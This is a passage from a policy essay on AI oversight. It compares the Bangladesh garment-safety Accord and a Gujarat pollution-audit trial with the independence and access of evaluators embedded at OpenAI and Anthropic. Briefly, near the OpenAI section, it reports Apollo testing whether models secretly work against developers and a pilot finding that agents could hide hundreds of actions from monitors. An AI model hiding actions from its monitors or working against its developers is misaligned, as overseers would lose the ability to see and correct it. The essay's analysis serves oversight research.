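5. If a factory refused to take part, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

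Workers could therefore read about the hazards in their own building. But the agreement kept confidential which brand bought from which factory, so publication exposed the factories much more than the brands. The brands, the strongest party, kept some protection from public scrutiny even though the workers had chosen the witnesses.

### What the witnesses reported

In April 2017 the four groups published a progress report, *Bangladesh Accord* (2017). Factories had corrected 79% of the 85,995 hazards found in the first inspections. Engineers had identified 32 buildings at risk of catastrophic collapse, all of which had either closed or undergone urgent repairs.

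The witnesses strongly supported the programme but also reported its failures. Only about 100 of the 1,649 factories had finished every repair or said they had. Most of the outstanding work was past its deadline and included a disproportionate share of the expensive items, such as sprinklers and major structural repairs. The witnesses blamed slow factories and a substantial number of brands, some of which had not given their suppliers enough financial help.

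The witnesses knew of particular factories that had asked for money and been wrongly refused, and believed that others had been afraid to ask. They couldn't show how common this was, because the 2013 agreement did not require brands to disclose, even to the programme's own staff, how much they had spent on helping factories. An outsider who wants to protect the weaker party needs a right to see the stronger party's records, and the agreement gave no such right over this spending, the issue that mattered most to factories.

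### What the arbitration claims achieved

The unions, unlike the witnesses, could bring a complaint against a brand to the steering committee and then to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision.

They tried this against two brands in 2016, alleging that each had failed to make its suppliers finish repairs on time and failed to make the repairs affordable. In each case the committee could not agree on whether the complaint had merit. In at least one case, the three brand members opposed the three union members, and the ILO chair could not break the tie.

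The unions then began arbitrations on 8 July and 11 October. The brands replied that a deadlock was not a decision, so there was nothing to appeal. The arbitrators rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). If it had succeeded, the brands' three members could have blocked any claim by voting against it.

The same order made basic facts about the cases public but kept the brands' names secret. The arbitrators listed eight features that gave the public a real interest in the agreement. One was that campaign groups had signed it as witnesses, so their signatures had a small legal effect.

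Both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled on whether they had broken the agreement. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) dates the settlements to December 2017 and January 2018. IndustriALL, one of the two union federations, says the brand in the second settlement agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for supporting workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, which would cover only a small part of the cost of rebuilding a weak column. But in IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, an official of the federation said a settlement of that size would have been "unthinkable" before the agreement.

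The unions needed lawyers who worked for free, and each case took more than a year to settle. Even so, two brands paid money they had not paid in response to any report. The inspections probably helped, because they had set the deadlines that the unions accused the brands of ignoring.

### The brands' rival scheme

Gap, Walmart and other mostly American companies objected to being legally bound and started the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. It had similar inspections but no union signatories.

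| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | More than 200 | 29, all but one from North America |
| Role of unions | Signatories with half the votes | Advice only |
| Other outsiders | ILO chair without a vote, four witnesses | Independent chair and three outside experts on the board |
| Inspection reports | Published | Published |
| What bound the brands legally | Safety duties as well as fees | Fees |
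| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Hazards corrected | More than 90% by June 2019 | 93% by December 2018 |

The Alliance's final figure comes from its own last report, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The figure for the Bangladesh Accord also comes from a sympathetic source, the four witnesses' *The Bangladesh Accord continues to operate* (2019).

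On these numbers, the Alliance, which the brands ran themselves, got workers roughly the same repairs as its rival and was quicker to drop bad suppliers. This counts against the view that the weaker party must have its own witness. However, the two schemes affected each other. Donaghey and Reinecke, who interviewed people involved in both, conclude that the Alliance had to copy much of its rival's approach to look credible, and that this made it stronger than it would have been alone. For example, the Alliance initially had no rule against punishing workers and added one about nine months later, after its labour committee asked for it.

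The percentages also give a missing fire door the same weight as a failing column. If the 93% covers only the factories that stayed in the scheme, the Alliance would have raised that figure by dropping 178 factories that had made too little progress.

The schemes differed more in how they treated a worker who complained. Under the Bangladesh Accord, a worker could refuse to enter a building that she reasonably believed was unsafe, and a factory that retaliated could lose the business of every brand that had signed. The Alliance protected her only if she faced imminent and serious danger to her life, and it let each brand decide whether to keep buying from a factory that punished her. The four witnesses report that the Bangladesh Accord's complaints process got union leaders their jobs back after factories had fired them for reporting missed repairs, and they credit the Accord's binding terms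 for this.

### Watching and the threat of lost orders

The same four witnesses signed for every factory in the Bangladesh Accord, so nobody can compare its factories with and without witnesses. Researchers have, however, studied the separate effects of inspecting a factory and of threatening it with the loss of orders.

Amengual and Distelhorst (2025), in *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, studied how Gap graded its suppliers around the world on labour standards. They compared factories that narrowly failed with factories that narrowly passed. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the grade, so any later difference is probably due to it. When Gap had no policy of dropping poor performers, a failing grade produced no improvement. Once Gap threatened to stop buying from poor performers, failing raised a factory's chance of passing a later audit by 22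 percentage points. An earlier version, *Cooperation and Punishment* (2020), reports a precisely estimated, near-zero effect for grades without penalties, using data from over a thousand factories.

This is strong evidence that telling a factory it has failed isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against witnesses, because Gap was grading its own suppliers. A witness who tells unions, newspapers and other buyers might create a threat that a private grade does not. Gap also needed the audits to know which factories to threaten.

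A second study, Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, examines monitoring by workers inside the factories. Boudreau worked with the Alliance on a randomised trial at 84 factories. Bangladeshi law required joint safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance enforced this rule for six months at half the factories. Committees there met more often and checked for more risks. An index of physical safety rose by 0.16 standard deviations, a small gain, and the share of workers visiting the clinic fell by about 15% at the factories with usable records. Four or five months later, the index was still higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Badly managed factories did not improve. The Alliance helped pay for the trial but had no right to veto the paper.

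Boudreau's result doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring either, since all 84 factories depended on Alliance brands for orders. It suggests that giving the weaker party a better view helps somewhat when a powerful buyer already cares about what monitoring finds.

Protection can also cost the people it is meant for. Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025), in *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, surveyed 322 clothing firms and found that joining either scheme raised labour productivity but not profits or access to markets. Owners therefore had a reason to resent paying for repairs. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* estimates that women's wages in the industry were about 20% lower by 2016 than they would otherwise have been. That study covers all the changes after Rana Plaza, so it doesn't show that the Bangladesh Accord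 caused the loss, and Boudreau found no fall in wages from stronger committees.

The inspectors and the threat of lost orders seem to have made the largest difference. The inspectors found the hazards, and the threat got owners to fix them. Arbitration led two brands to pay. The four witnesses probably mattered most before the signing, when they helped write terms that the brands would not have written on their own.

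The witnesses couldn't protect those terms afterwards. In 2018 factory owners, with the government's support, attacked the Bangladesh Accord, and the government threatened to shut it down. In 2019 the brands and unions agreed to hand its daily work to a new council that owners would help to run. After a month of disagreement over what the deal meant, the witnesses warned publicly that the dispute could harm safety, but the handover went ahead. Workers' organisations held half the power under the Accord and now hold a third on the council. In *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), three of the four witness groups complain that the council enforces repairs more slowly and less strictly. These groups lost the argument over the handover in 2019, so their verdict needs independent support.

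The factory owners were weaker than the brands but stronger than the workers, and the 2013 agreement imposed costs on them without giving them a vote. An AI agreement could also create opponents in the same position.

### Who was outside the room in Washington

In early August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and agreed on a voluntary framework for the government to review new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

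She says developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and raise national security risks, but her source said it doesn't clearly define either term. The public doesn't know which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models.

Several groups were on the outside, for different reasons:

- Smaller American developers can't tell whether their next model will count, and they fear that the largest companies are shaping the rules.
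- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. Others have pointed out that companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles.
- No European company is among those that Nolan names, although France's Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.
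- Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models close to the American frontier. The framework therefore seems to miss the foreign models that worry Washington most.

These companies are not all weak. Alibaba is enormous, and Meta has released open-weight models but took part in the talks. Being left out could also help one company and hurt another. A developer that sells to banks may lose business without official approval, while one that only wants to catch up gains a month to do so.

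Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. The government could publish which models it expects to see, and what happens if one does badly, while keeping the tests secret. Keeping them secret has a plausible purpose, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them.

For a trailing developer such as B, a secret review has little value as a witness. Reports suggest that a company's own staff would have limited access to a model during its review. If so, A briefly could not fully use its new model to speed up its research, and B badly wants to know when that happens. But if the framework is unpublished, B might never learn whether A had submitted the model at all.

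### What a witness could offer a trailing developer, and what it could cost

B would gain most from evidence that A is keeping its word. Without a witness, B could try to hire A's former staff or study A's products, but neither would tell it much about a training run that has just begun. If the witness also reports publicly, B gets allies it couldn't recruit alone, such as customers and legislators.

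The earlier calculation showed that B may need a closer look at A than A gets at B. A has little reason to agree unless someone else wants it too. The garment unions got their terms when the public was angry with the brands. Smaller developers might do better by negotiating together and choosing one shared witness.

A witness would also learn B's secrets. As the trailing developer, B may have one advantage, such as a cheaper way to train. If that leaked, A could apply it to many more chips and gain more from it than B had. The Bangladesh Accord published hazards but kept the brands' order volumes confidential. Similarly, a witness could publish whether B had kept its promise without revealing how B's models work.

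Oversight can also cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. To use invented numbers, suppose that an auditor, the staff to deal with it and the monitoring equipment cost each company $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion and 5% for one that earns $400 million. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that if the White House accord became law, mid-sized and open-weight developers would bear the full cost of building the structure the accord describes. It adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has called the leading companies' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors.

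A and B needn't pay equal shares of a witness's costs. Each brand in the Bangladesh Accord contributed in proportion to how much clothing it made in the country, up to $500,000 a year. A and B could pay in proportion to their revenue or computing power, preferably without a cap, since a cap mainly helps the largest member. But B would still have to find staff to answer the inspector's questions, and it has fewer people to spare than A.

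### Placing duties only on the largest developers

The leading companies reply that rules needn't apply to small developers. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency duties for only the largest developers, and suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. In his September essay, Amodei called for regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies".

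The American Conservative is skeptical of these proposals and compares them to a plan from the Great Depression by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. Swope also meant to cover only firms with more than 50 employees. The comparison shows that an arrangement can harm customers even if it exempts small firms, because the large firms may stop competing. The exemption could still help the small firms.

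A size limit answers a start-up's complaint fairly well, but it helps B much less. If B is close enough to threaten A's lead, A will not agree to wait while B trains freely, so the agreement has to cover B. B is then in the worst position, because it is large enough to have the duties but much poorer than A. A limit based on revenue could also miss a developer that gives away a very capable model and earns little from it.

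Any fixed limit on computing power will cover more companies as chips become cheaper, so someone has to keep revising it. The trailing developers would want a say in those revisions. Under the Bangladesh Accord's 2013 rules, changing how the programme was governed required five of the committee's six votes, so neither the brands nor the unions could do it without support from the other.

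## Whether evaluators inside AI companies can be independent and see enough

The Bangladesh Accord had an independent inspector, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators, decide what those evaluators may see and in some cases pay them. Developer B therefore has to ask whether an evaluator that developer A let in would report bad news about A. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in western India.

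### Auditors who depended on the polluter

The state of Gujarat required its dirtier factories to send the environmental regulator a yearly audit of their pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported heavy pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there at once:

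1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the engineers' figures.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, when about 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. In response, the plants cut their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly through cuts at the worst plants.

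Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They were more honest about the plants the researchers had assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them, so the difference between the systems did not come only from choosing better auditors.

The trial can't separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the repeat measurements. The plants also had reason to care about the reports, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. In a second trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), many of the same researchers roughly doubled official inspections at some plants. The inspectors found more violations, but average emissions did not measurably fall. The researchers' explanation was that the regulator already aimed its own visits at the worst polluters, whom it was most likely to punish, and the extra random visits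 mostly reached plants it would have left alone.

### A common pool for AI assessors

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a similar pool for AI. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

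A pool would remove only some of A's influence. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may own shares in a company where they used to work, or hope for a job at one they are reviewing. A would probably also be the largest contributor, so the fund's managers might hesitate to upset it. The managers would be safer if A had to pay several years in advance.

The proposal doesn't include random assignment of evaluators. Only a few organisations can do this work, but even a draw among four or five would stop A from picking its favourite. Repeat checks might be easier than they were in Gujarat, because A can keep an exact copy of a model. A second team could then run the first team's tests on it months later. An interview with an employee would be much harder to repeat.

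### What evaluators say they need

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, six days after Amodei and Altman had promised to admit evaluators. They asked for at least five things:

1. No AI company should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
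2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their access, speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company should have a limited time to redact material, and only for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
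5. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter is partly a negotiating position, because some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which have since become evaluators at these companies. But Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many other academics also signed it.

The Gujarat evidence suggests that the fourth condition may matter more than the ban on payment that depends on findings. Under the old system, no contract paid auditors for a good result, but worrying about whether the plant would hire them again was enough to make them lie.

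Access determines how much an honest evaluator can conclude. Brundage and colleagues spell this out for each of the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*:

1. The auditor spends a limited time on particular systems and relies heavily on what the company supplies. It can conclude that the company's claims fit the evidence it saw.
2. The auditor has wider access to internal records, staff and procedures. It can check the company's account against its records and judge how the company works as well as how its models behave.
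3. The auditor has continuing access and takes much less on trust. It can be confident that a claim is still true, though an elaborate deception might succeed.
4. The auditor checks continuously, using methods designed to withstand deception. It can vouch for a claim even if the company is trying to cheat.

The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A and B would ideally want the fourth, since each worries about a deliberate secret run.

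### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works.

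The terms below come mainly from statements by OpenAI and Apollo, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo's access, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* covers contact with staff.

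| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Staff and internal messages | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Employees selected by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others; no Slack | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
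| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Not reported | Access to staff not reported; no Slack | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers who can explain the tests; no Slack | May publish after redaction, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
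| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not reported | Works with OpenAI's researchers; no Slack | Reports mainly to those researchers and publishes some findings |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the listed evaluators could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Evaluators without Slack access have to know what to ask, so they may miss problems that an employee might notice in colleagues' conversations.

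Apollo's rules on interviews are particularly restrictive. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and the right to report a refusal is valuable. But if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who knew about a secret training run would be unlikely to come forward on those terms.

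Mowshowitz objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR wanted a broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. Within the chosen training run, METR will set its own priorities.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that when he heard outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both may resent their dismissal, but Korbak knows the subject well because he was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said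 the dismissals involved improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A spokesperson added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are fair points about a pilot, but the agreements fall well short of the standard Altman himself set in September.

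They do improve on an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and that their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose its redactions. The researchers still found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. A narrow review can evidently find faults when a company wants to fix them, but it is less suited to cases where the company is hiding something.

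### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic gave METR considerably more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic plans three tiers:

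| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that redactions must fit narrow categories fixed in advance, and that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague. This is close to the Forum's fifth condition and much better than a list of approved employees.

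The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the models). Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for its rivals could leak the designs, though it says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. A and B would have to examine the architecture exception carefully, because if a new design let A train a better model on the same chips, METR might see the results but not how A achieved them.

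SecureBio has far less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's publication rights afterwards. A favourable review from a first-tier evaluator should carry little weight with B, because B can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published.

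Even METR's better terms came from bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

In a separate project, METR showed that it will publish findings that are awkward for Anthropic. In early November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had spent the autumn asking the industry to slow down, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

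But Anthropic redacted a lot of that report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also apply to nearly everything B would want to know about how quickly A was progressing.

### Who pays Accenture and METR

Anthropic's other large partnership is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Accenture describes its own $1 billion more loosely, as an investment in AI safety. Neither figure is the price of the contract, which the companies do not give, and Anthropic's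 total could include money it spends on its own staff.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that the work is too urgent to wait. Until then, Accenture is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the trial, when they were paid by the plants they audited.

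Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of the total. Its work helping clients adopt Claude is a more serious conflict. In December 2025 the two companies formed a group to do this, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. The arrangement therefore seems to fail the Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the company under review. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that Accenture will also work with other developers, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic but won't remove that conflict.

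METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own money for its work inside Anthropic. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropic donors together. It does accept free use of models, which has value, and did so for the Hugging Face investigation.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Social ties can make someone more lenient, so a rival would be right to want them disclosed. But the November report is some evidence that METR doesn't protect Anthropic from embarrassment.

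Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. Its help may benefit OpenAI's researchers a great deal, but B couldn't treat Goodfire as a witness against OpenAI.

### What these evaluators are witnesses to

Most of the evaluators check one company's claims about itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures taken against them. Apollo's project follows this pattern and has four claims to test, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Confirming all four would not rule out that OpenAI is racing other developers.

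Anthropic wants its evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, as well as to test its models. That makes METR a witness to a promise, but Anthropic made that promise to the public and can revise it on its own. No evaluator is checking a promise between companies, since no such promise is publicly known.

METR comes closest to the shared auditor that A and B might want, because it works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can't do that job yet. At OpenAI it is studying a single training run. At Anthropic its embedded team has to keep its work secret, even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If that team learned that Anthropic had started an enormous new training run, it could not simply tell OpenAI.

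### What B would need from A's evaluator

In the earlier calculation, p was the chance in each period that B would learn of a secret breach. With an evaluator inside A, p is the chance that the evaluator finds the breach multiplied by the chance that the news then reaches B.

Suppose the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a secret run. If B always hears about what it finds, p is 0.6. If redactions and approvals mean that B hears only a third of the time, p falls to 0.2, which is too low to restrain even an equal rival. Restraining the leader that loses less from a race requires a p of at least 0.5, so B would have to hear at least five times out of six. More access therefore helps B little if the evaluator can't report what it finds.

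B would want at least three changes to the present arrangements.

The evaluators at both companies would have to use a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum points to AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to adopt. A common standard would help B know how A's evaluator had worked. A and B would still have to define the promise, including how large a training run must be to count and whether improving an old model is allowed.

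The evaluator would also need a right to report to the rival. The report could be very short: A has kept the promise, A has broken it, or the evaluator can't tell. A would agree beforehand not to redact or delay it. Anthropic lists computing power and training among the subjects it considers commercially sensitive, so a developer would be giving up some sensitive information, but it could keep its designs and methods secret.

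The agreement would need a rule for a verdict of "can't tell", because otherwise A could break its promise, deny access and leave B unsure whether a breach had occurred. For example, A might have ten days to restore access before B was free to resume training. METR's present right to challenge redactions in public is a poor substitute. If METR objected to a missing passage about training, B might suspect a breach when A was only hiding a clever technique.

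Finally, A must not be able to dismiss the evaluator when it suits A. The contract could require A to get B's agreement before ending it, or at least to give several months' notice, and to pay the fees in advance. The evaluator could also send B a statement on a fixed day each week, so that a missing statement would be a warning even if A had locked the evaluator out. The law Amodei proposes could stop a developer from removing all its evaluators, but the developer might still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one unless the law also covered appointments.

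### When officials ask for the evaluator's records

An evaluator who works like an employee collects a lot of sensitive material that government investigators may want, including interviews, internal messages and the evaluator's own draft findings.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation covered METR as well as the leading developers. Two weeks later the agency sent legal demands for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios, cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that other organisations would receive demands later. Lawyers on either side of a lawsuit might also ask for an evaluator's notes as evidence, for example in the case California brought against OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control"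 in 80 incidents.

American courts have given auditors little protection from such demands. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers on an oil company. An appeals court had protected the papers because it feared companies would otherwise be less open with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It described the auditor as a "public watchdog" and reasoned that a company would still cooperate, because an auditor who suspected it of hiding something could refuse to approve its accounts.

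That reasoning is weaker for AI. A public company needs an approved audit to satisfy investors and regulators, but A can carry on without a favourable report from METR. If A's lawyers expect METR's notes to reach the FTC, they can advise A to narrow METR's access. An employee who would speak frankly to METR might say nothing if an official could later read a record of the conversation.

Something similar happened to Boston College, which had promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews secret until they died. American courts ordered the college to hand over some of the interviews, and the police in Northern Ireland received the recordings in 2013. The college later offered to return the remaining interviews to the interviewees. Few former paramilitaries are likely to agree to such a project again.

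But the power to demand records can also help B. If A persuaded an evaluator to leave a breach out of its report, the FTC might still find it in the evaluator's notes. Knowing this, the evaluator would have another reason to be honest. The FTC generally has to keep such records confidential, though it could use them in a case against A.

A and B could reduce the effect on candour by deciding which records an evaluator keeps, for how long, and whether interview notes include names. They would have to do this before an investigation begins, because destroying evidence afterwards could be a crime. An evaluator could also leave technical logs with A and keep only their cryptographic fingerprints. That wouldn't work for interviews, because few employees would speak freely if A kept the notes.
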